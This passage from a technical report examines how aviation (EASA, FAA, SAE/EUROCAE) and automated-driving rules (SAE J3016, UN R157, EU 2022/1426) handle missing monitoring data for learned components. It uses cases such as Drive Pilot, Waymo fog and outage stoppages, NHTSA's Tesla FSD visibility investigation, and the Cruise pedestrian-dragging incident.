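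Boeing also limited how often and how strongly MCAS can act, which helps if both sensors are wrong in the same way. For the air taxi, a second height source would reveal many false readings, but designers should also ask what the aircraft would do if both sources gave the same wrong height.

### What EASA asks of learned components

EASA has not yet written rules for learned components that are as specific as those for satellite navigation. Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024, sets out objectives for two levels of AI. Level 1 systems assist a person, while Level 2 systems work with a person and may make some decisions or take some actions automatically under that person's oversight. Several objectives are relevant to a missing reading, but none of those in the table specifies what the component should do when the monitor has no data.

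| Objective | What the developer should provide | Bearing on missing monitoring data |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-05 | A way to monitor whether inputs are within the ODD, in range and distribution | No response specified |
| EXP-06 and EXP-07 | Monitoring of the component's performance and confidence | No response specified |
| EXP-08 | A record of the monitoring results | "Unknown" is recorded only if the monitor can return it |
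| EXP-18 | User training for the possible results of monitoring | Relevant if "unknown" is a possible result |
| EXP-19 | Timely information about unsafe operating conditions | Relevant if an undetermined domain counts as unsafe |
| HF-31 to HF-34 | Diagnosis of failures, help in responding, and logs | Relevant if losing the data counts as a failure |
| SRM-01 and SRM-02 | Extra protection if other assurance leaves too much risk | Covers monitoring of outputs, not gaps in inputs |

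EXP-05 calls for a system "with the ability to monitor" its inputs. A developer could read this narrowly and claim to meet the objective with a monitor that works only while its sensors do. The explanation around the objective suggests a broader reading. It gives the purpose as finding out whether operating conditions remain within the ODD, which a monitor can't do without data.

The word "inputs" leaves another gap. The person detector receives images but not height, so a developer who checked only the network's inputs could leave out the height limit. EXP-05 refers to the inputs of the whole AI-based system, which can include the flight controller's data, but only if the developer defines the system's boundary that way.

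Missing data also affect the check on distribution. Suppose a component operates for 70 hours in bright light and 30 at dusk, and its light sensor gives no reading for half of the dusk hours. The remaining record has 70 bright hours and 15 dusk hours, so bright light appears to make up 82% of use instead of 70%. A developer who deletes the gaps will underestimate how often the component operates in poor light. EASA's guidance on recording calls for enough information to reconstruct the inputs and outputs around a deviation, and a log that records each gap and its time would serve that purpose far better than one that leaves the gaps out.

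EXP-19 gives the best support for telling the crew. Its wording closely follows CS 25.1309(c), an existing certification rule for large aircraft that requires crews to receive information about unsafe system operating conditions so that they can correct them. If a pilot intends to land because the detector found nobody, losing the evidence that the detector is inside its ODD is plausibly an unsafe condition.

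EASA's suggested ways to meet the failure-management objectives include telling users what failed and how this affects the results, and offering them backup systems, manual processes or alternative sources of information. For the air taxi, a useful message would be "height lost, empty-site result not valid", followed by an option such as climbing away. EASA developed these objectives mainly for Level 2 systems, so the developer of a simple Level 1 aid may have to rely on older rules for cockpit design.

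EASA does describe a degraded mode in detail for spoken-language interfaces. If an interface detects that it is no longer accurate enough, it should announce that it is about to suspend speech, offer another way to communicate, and confirm that the replacement works. EASA calls just muting it "neither sufficient nor acceptable". The same sequence would suit a detector that has lost the data needed to check its operating domain, but the guidance applies it only to speech.

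### Where passivation fits

In SRM-01, EASA asks the developer to decide whether gaps in explainability or learning assurance leave a risk that needs another layer of protection. In SRM-02, it suggests providing that layer by monitoring the component's output and *passivating* the AI-based system (taking it out of action), with recovery through a traditional backup. It also suggests letting the user switch off a function whose errors are distracting. The developer may use these means, but the text does not generally require shutting the system down whenever it leaves its ODD.

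A person detector that is too high to detect anyone gives the same output as it would over an empty site, so an output monitor can't catch the failure. A missing height measurement therefore has to trigger passivation directly.

EASA does not allow this extra layer of protection to make up for a weak safety assessment. The assessment has to cover the layer itself and may require it to be independent of the learned component. Engineers would do well to include the loss of monitoring data in that assessment as a failure with its own cause, rate and effect, including any effect on the fallback.

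Issue 02 also lists over-reliance among the errors that AI may encourage. As a system becomes more dependable, people may rely on it without understanding how it can fail, which makes mistakes more likely on the rare occasions when it does. This matters for EXP-18 because a pilot who has seen an "unknown domain" warning only in a manual may respond no better than the crew of Flight 447. Training should therefore include the warning appearing suddenly late in an approach.

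### From guidance to rules

EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, dates from 10 November 2025 and responds to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act. AIN reports that its guidance covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and that EASA planned a second notice for 2026. EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking task also list rules on air taxis and drone traffic among those affected.

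The section of the AI Act behind the proposal requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as a way to achieve this. It also calls for human oversight, which can include a stop button. The Act has no specific provision for cases where nobody can check whether a system is within its ODD. A stop button only partly solves this problem in flight, because the aircraft must keep flying after the AI has stopped.

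Missing sensor and integrity data matters more under Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends to Level 3, or advanced automation. EASA describes Level 3 as opening the way to operations in which the human user is remote or absent. The agency published the proposal on 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026) and took comments until 12 August. Its announcement does not mention missing monitoring data.

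*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Issue 03, describes two forms of oversight for this level. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. In delegated oversight, an independent system does the monitoring. If the domain becomes undetermined under remote oversight and the monitor raises no alert, the person has no reason to intervene. Delegated oversight helps with this only if the independent system has its own source of the missing data or can respond safely without them.

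The post also describes "shadow operations", in which a system runs in service to gather real-world data. Before giving the component any authority, developers could use such a trial to record how often the monitor returns "unknown", for how long, and in what weather. Those figures would show whether the fallback will be used rarely or as often as one flight in ten.

In the conference paper, EASA suggests questions for authorities to ask developers. Two of them would prompt discussion of a missing reading even without a dedicated rule: whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. EASA adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

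### The industry standard in draft

EASA's objectives leave developers to work out many of the engineering details, and a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE is writing a standard to help (SAE ARP6983, EUROCAE ED-324). A first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and use cases are due in mid-2027.

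SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA technical meeting, describes the seventh draft of the standard. The first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. It leaves out human factors, so it will not specify how to hand control to a pilot, although a separate report on that subject is being prepared.

The draft also covers learned components only up to development assurance level C. The levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure has no effect on safety. Level C corresponds to a "major" failure, which significantly reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload. A detector that could by itself cause an air taxi to land on someone would almost certainly need a higher level.

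Existing practice offers a way around this limit. If a catastrophe requires two independent items to fail, engineers may be able to develop one to level A and the other to level C. A learned detector could then work alongside a thoroughly assured conventional system that also has to find the site clear. But this works only while the conventional system is operating. If both need the satellite position, losing that signal removes the protection that justified the detector's lower level, and leaves the detector in a role it was not approved for.

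According to the presentation, the draft treats sensors and other supporting hardware as "random hardware", meaning that engineers handle their failures statistically. This suits a broken connector, but it works less well for ice or radio interference, which can disable several sensors together in the same conditions that make the learned component less reliable. A safety assessment can include such common causes, but someone has to connect the loss of the sensor with the loss of the claim that the component is within its operating domain. The slides contain no rule for a monitor that has no data.

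The same slides describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. That is a judgement about the product, and a qualified detector can still be in an undetermined domain on a particular approach. The pilot therefore cannot tell from the detector's qualification whether to trust the picture.

### The FAA's approach

The FAA has moved more slowly towards detailed requirements. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes systems that finish learning before entering service from those that keep learning in use. It favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and working within existing aviation rules and industry standards. The roadmap contains no objective for developers comparable to EXP-05.

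An applicant in the United States must therefore start with the ordinary certification rules. For large aeroplanes, those rules require essential equipment, with or without a learned component, to perform its intended function under any foreseeable operating condition. A lost height reading is foreseeable, so the applicant would have to show what the aircraft does next, even though no rule mentions an operational design domain (ODD).

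## How automated driving handles missing sensor data

Most rules for automated cars refer to the operational design domain (ODD) of the whole driving system and require the car to recognise when its conditions no longer hold. Few cover conditions that the car can no longer check. The usual fallback is to stop, which can endanger people when the car is in traffic.

### Who takes over at each level

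SAE International's standard J3016 (2021) divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, according to how a person and the system share the driving, including who performs the fallback.

| Level | Who drives while the system is on | Who performs the fallback | Example of a fault in J3016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed, and the driver supervises | The driver, immediately | A camera fails, and the feature displays a message and disengages (SAE gives this example for Level 1) |
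| 3 | The system | A "fallback-ready user", after a request to intervene | A radar fails, and the car requests a takeover, slows down and keeps driving for several seconds |
| 4 | The system | The system | A computing module fails, and a backup module brings the car to a minimal risk condition |

A driver using a Level 2 system should already be watching the road, so the system may disengage immediately. This fallback fails if the driver has stopped watching or doesn't realise that the system has lost sensor data.

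At Level 3 the user may look away but has to take over when asked. In SAE's radar example, the car keeps driving while the user takes over, even though it can no longer reliably detect objects in its path. In five seconds at 100 km/h it would cover 139 m. A Level 3 vehicle has to manage every urgent situation itself before it hands over, according to an interview about J3016 in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), an SAE magazine. The manufacturer therefore needs a tested reduced mode for the seconds after each sensor failure, even though a person is the official fallback.

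Only Level 4 and 5 systems must always be able to reach a minimal risk condition by themselves, though a Level 3 car may sometimes do so, for instance when the hard shoulder is free. SAE allows the system to limit its speed during the fallback and to operate outside its ODD for a time. A car in an undetermined domain needs this permission because it has to keep driving until it reaches a safe place. But SAE calls its levels descriptive rather than normative, so a developer can't use the standard as evidence that driving outside the ODD for a minute is safe.

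J3016 also describes a last resort, the *failure mitigation strategy*, a vehicle function separate from the automated driving system that brakes the car to a stop in its path. It acts if a Level 3 user ignores a request to take over for too long, or if a failure leaves the driving system unable to control the car.

### System failure or ODD exit?

Under J3016, either an exit from the ODD or a system failure triggers the fallback. SAE defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably performing its part of the driving on a sustained basis.

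Suppose a Level 3 car may drive itself only in dry weather or light rain, and only its domain monitor uses the rain sensor. The sensor fails on a dry day. The car is still within its ODD, and its cameras and radar detect other vehicles as well as before, so neither trigger clearly applies.

"System failure" fits better. SAE's notes apply the term to failures that prevent a system from "performing at full capability according to design intention". SAE also gives a Level 3 system the task of determining whether it is about to exceed the limits of its ODD, and a car with no rain reading can't determine this for rain. Even if the definition refers only to driving and not to monitoring the ODD, as a developer could object, nobody can claim that the car still drives reliably unless there is evidence that its test results apply to the present conditions.

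Other cases are harder to place:

| Situation | Has something malfunctioned? | Has the car left its ODD? | Trigger under J3016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The radar that detects obstacles fails | Yes | No | System failure |
| A working sensor measures heavy rain | No | Yes | ODD exit |
| The rain sensor fails | Yes | Unknown | System failure, on the reading above |
| The car never had a rain sensor | No | Unknown | Neither, unless other evidence shows an exit |
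| Low sun briefly dazzles a working camera on a Level 2 car | No | Only if the ODD excludes glare | ODD exit or neither |

If a car never had a rain sensor, the sensor's absence causes no event during the trip that could start a fallback. SAE's definition of "system failure" excludes brief lapses at Level 1 or 2, such as those caused by glare, when they come from a design limitation and don't otherwise stop the system from doing its part. The driver is supposed to cover these lapses.

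Whether developers treat a missing reading as a sensor failure or only as a possible exit from the operational design domain (ODD) affects how soon the car reacts. A car can often foresee an ODD exit, for example from a map that shows where the motorway ends, and request a takeover a kilometre in advance, but a sensor failure comes without such notice. If developers treat the missing reading as a failure, the fallback starts as soon as the car detects the loss, rather than possibly waiting for signs of heavy rain.

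J3016 allows for short gaps. In one example, a Level 3 car whose operational design domain requires clearly visible lane lines reaches a short stretch where they are obscured. It uses other sensors, a digital map or the vehicle ahead to stay in its lane until the lines reappear. When the lines disappear again for longer, it asks the user to take over. The car can therefore rely on other evidence for a limited time, but SAE doesn't specify how long. If the uncertainty in the car's sideways position grew by 0.1 m per second and the lane left a margin of 0.5 m, the limit would be five seconds, or about 180 m at 130 km/h.

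### What the rules require

SAE supplies the vocabulary, while regulators set the duties. The table compares two regulations with two sets of official guidelines.

| Rule | What the vehicle must detect | Response | Stated times and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, for automated lane keeping at Level 3 | Failures, shorter detection range, and loss of any condition for activation | Takeover request, then an automatic stop if the driver does not respond | Stronger warning within 4 s; automatic stop no earlier than 10 s after the request, except after a severe failure; braking normally up to 4 m/s² |
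| EU Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles | Failures, ODD conditions that no longer hold, and approaching exits | Minimal risk manoeuvre | No wait for a driver; braking normally up to 4 m/s² |
| UN guidelines of 2024 for automated driving systems | Failures and the limits of the ODD | Handover to a user if one is available, otherwise a minimal risk condition | No fixed times |
| Chinese industry ministry's opinions of 2021 | System failures, and whether the operational design conditions still hold | Measures to reach a minimal risk condition | No fixed times |

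Regulation 157 has been in force since 22 January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. The regulation first limited automated lane keeping to 60 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), amendments adopted in 2022 raised the maximum to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and minimal risk manoeuvres.

The regulation is close to the strict rule from the safety-case argument. A driver can activate the system only if the surroundings are suitable, no relevant failure is present and a self-check has given "positive confirmation". The system must also keep confirming its performance while it runs, so finding no fault is not enough. One example in the regulation is checking that the system has detected at least one object at its full declared range since the vehicle started. If the self-check covers the rain sensor and that sensor stops responding, the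 system loses its confirmation and the car must request a takeover immediately.

The protection is weaker for a condition that the self-check doesn't cover. The manufacturer must describe how the car detects and compensates for surroundings that shorten its detection range, for instance by slowing down or not activating. An approval authority must then judge whether the description covers the loss of the relevant data.

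The ten-second wait gives the driver time, but the car may have to travel a long way on its remaining sensors. At 60 km/h, it covers 167 m during the wait and another 35 m while braking at 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, the distances are 361 m and 163 m, and the car takes 19 s in total to stop. Slowing down during the wait may shorten the distance. If the car does not slow down, the manufacturer needs evidence that it can drive safely for more than half a kilometre after the failure. Without that evidence, the manufacturer has good reason to class the failure as severe and have the car begin stopping immediately.

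The EU regulation covers vehicles such as driverless shuttles, so it can't rely on a driver. The vehicle has to stop in the safest possible place, and it may leave this minimal risk condition only after self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. The duty to stop applies when the conditions of the operational design domain are "not or no longer" fulfilled, which leaves open what the vehicle must do when it cannot determine whether they are met. The vehicle must also detect and respond to failures, so a developer can close this gap by treating the loss of monitoring data as a failure.

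China's national standard on driving automation, GB/T 40429-2021, uses the broader concept of *operational design conditions*, which include the ODD, the state of the driver or passengers, and the state of the vehicle. If a developer lists a working rain sensor as part of the vehicle's required state, a reported failure of that sensor puts the system outside its operational design conditions, even though nobody knows whether it is raining too hard. This resembles the sensor-health parameters that Kaakai and colleagues propose for aircraft, and it also misses failures of unlisted sensors and errors that go unreported.

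On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted a far more general regulation for fully driverless systems, which will be UN Regulation 185 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared method for validating the vehicles. Regulation 157 came into force about seven months after its adoption. If the new regulation takes as long, it will come into force in January 2027.

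The new regulation requires manufacturers to run a safety management system and use a safety case to show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. A parallel proposal for a global technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), also requires validation by simulation, track tests and road tests, followed by monitoring in service. Manufacturers would have to explain in the safety case why the vehicle's response to a missing reading is safe enough, and meeting a fixed time limit would no longer be sufficient.

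The two UN regulations will overlap. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt a lane-keeping system from Regulation 157, including its ten-second rule, if the system already has approval under the new regulation. Accounts of earlier drafts may misstate the fallback requirements, which the working party amended shortly before adoption (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

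### A motorway system and a robotaxi service

Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot, a Level 3 motorway system, in Germany in 2022. Waymo runs a Level 4 robotaxi service in several US cities. The table is based on the companies' own descriptions, and on Regulation 157 for Drive Pilot's takeover requests.

| Problem | Drive Pilot | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked or faulty sensor | Self-checks, then a takeover request | Continuous fault checks, and wipers and heaters to clean the sensors; the car pulls over or stops if necessary |
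| Wet road or poor visibility | A moisture sensor in the wheel housing and other sensors; a takeover request if conditions are unsuitable | Estimates of rain and fog from the car's own sensors; the car can stop until conditions improve |
| Lost satellite position | Sensor data and a detailed map also help to locate the car; a takeover request if this is not enough | The car finds its position mainly by comparing sensor data with a stored map |

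The car's domain monitor uses the moisture sensor in the wheel housing, just as the DLR drone's monitor uses height data. Losing the sensor would therefore not change how the car perceives traffic.

Mercedes's Drive Pilot gives the driver up to ten seconds to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car brakes to a stop with its hazard lights on, calls the emergency service and unlocks its doors. Mercedes duplicated the steering, brakes and power supply so that the car can still be controlled after a fault.

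A Waymo car has no driver, so its response to a fault depends on the fault, the type of road and the traffic. Waymo has also used its cars' sensors to map fog across San Francisco, so data from one car can reveal poor visibility on a street before another car reaches it. Remote staff answer queries from the cars but do not drive them. SAE calls this "remote assistance".

Neither company's description includes the share of blocked sensors that its checks miss or the time the checks take, so the descriptions don't show how well these protections work.

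### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The main public case of a car failing to detect degraded sensing in time involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD is a Level 2 system, so a driver must supervise it throughout. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating FSD since October 2024.

Tesla's FSD relies entirely on cameras to see the road. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021. Tesla introduced a *degradation detection system* at that time, which is software meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver. The system checks for one kind of unsuitable condition, so it performs part of a domain monitor's function.

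The agency opened its preliminary evaluation after four crashes and eventually counted nine. One person died and another was injured. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

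As on the DLR drone, the same images feed both the driving software and the check on them, so glare that the check misses can look like an empty road. Radar could supply independent evidence, because it doesn't depend on visible light. If the radar detected a car 80 m ahead and the cameras detected nothing, the disagreement alone would be a reason to warn the driver. But many automotive radars have difficulty distinguishing a stopped car from a bridge or sign.

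Tesla started developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla has also described a "direct photon-counting" technique that it says eliminates degradation from glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had deployed the technique or in which cars.

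Nine crashes among millions of vehicles don't give a crash rate without the distance those vehicles drove on FSD in poor visibility. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, and the estimated number of vehicles rose from 2,410,002 to 3,203,754 (NHTSA, 2026). An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall (Electrek, 2026), so the defect is still an allegation.

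In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent on 2 July, NHTSA asked Tesla how long its system takes to recognise a visibility problem after it comes into view, how long the system then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. NHTSA also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h in fog, and its driver could see a stopped lorry from 120 m away. An attentive driver who reacts in 1.5 s and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 97 m to stop, which leaves the system 23 m, or about 0.8 s, to recognise the problem and warn the driver. A driver who needs 3 s to look up and react requires 138 m, so even a warning given the moment the lorry becomes visible would come too late, and the detector has to react to the fog well before then.

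A more sensitive detector would react earlier but give more false alarms. The letter asks about changes Tesla made to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused the system to miss more real problems. It also asks about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Drivers may find a quieter alert less annoying, but someone looking away can easily miss it.

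NHTSA also requests the training and test data for two versions of a "vision failsafe", including how many examples show fog, glare or airborne dust. This suggests the detector is itself a learned component. If so, its developers need evidence that it works on the kinds of glare and dust most likely to blind the cameras.

In its letter, the agency also asks about a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to changes in the detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. The letter does not describe the document's contents, and the title is not evidence that radar would have prevented any of the crashes.

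The letter also lists public statements about FSD, including Elon Musk's claim that it "can operate in all conditions". He was replying to a post that said FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Drivers who believe this claim have less reason to take over when fog appears. NHTSA notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard.

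A Level 2 car often uses another sensor to check whether its driver is paying attention, and that sensor can also fail. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* reports that in September 2026 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked whether the agency had evaluated Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera obstructed. If the road cameras and the cabin camera are both impaired, the car may have no clear view of the road and no evidence that the driver is watching it.

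Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for the question about reducing false detections to 23 September. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way.

### When stopped cars block the road

A Level 4 car does not need to hand over to a driver, but it still needs somewhere to stop. SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition covers both a stop in the current lane and a stop away from traffic. Stopping in the lane needs little sensing, but pulling over requires the car to check the adjacent lane and the kerb, which may depend on the sensors that have just failed.

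San Francisco has seen several cases in which robotaxis stopped or held up traffic, and they had different causes:

| Date | What happened | Cause | Had the cars lost sensing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Five Waymo cars blocked a residential street | Dense fog | Partly, because fog limited what working sensors could detect |
| August 2023 | About ten Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach district | Delayed wireless connections, which Cruise attributed to a large event | No |
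| December 2025 | Waymo cars stopped at junctions across the city | A power failure and a backlog of requests to remote staff | No |

Only the fog case closely resembles a missing sensor reading. The sensors were working, but they could not detect far enough ahead for the cars to keep driving with confidence. Waymo said afterwards that it planned software updates to improve how its cars drive and park in fog.

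The largest disruption began on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo, its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm a decision, and so many requests arrived at once that some cars waited a long time for an answer. The waiting cars added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service.

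The cameras had correctly detected that the traffic lights were off, but some cars still needed confirmation that they should proceed, and Waymo had designed the confirmation step for a smaller fleet. If cars send 60 requests a minute and staff can answer 50, then after half an hour 300 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one waits six minutes. A system that asks remote staff to resolve every undetermined operating domain would create the same kind of backlog whenever fog or snow affected many cars at once.

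Stopping is also riskier when a shared cause can stop many cars at once. If each car in a fleet of 800 has an isolated sensor fault once in 2,000 hours of driving, and each fault leaves it blocking the road for 20 minutes, an average of 0.13 cars are blocking a road at any moment. If fog stops 5% of the fleet, 40 cars block roads at the same time. A safety case that considers one stopped car at a time would miss the effect on ambulances and fire engines when many streets are blocked together.

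Waymo responded to the power failure by giving its cars information about outages, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and by changing when they ask for confirmation. If forecasts or other cars show that fog is approaching, an operator can stop accepting trips in the area and send its cars to park while their sensors still have a clear view.

Moving out of the lane can be more dangerous than staying in it. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. The engineering firm Exponent later found that the robotaxi's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The robotaxi then tried to reach a minimal risk condition by pulling over, and dragged the woman about 6 m. The software had no reading that she was under the car, and the missing information did not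 prevent it from moving.
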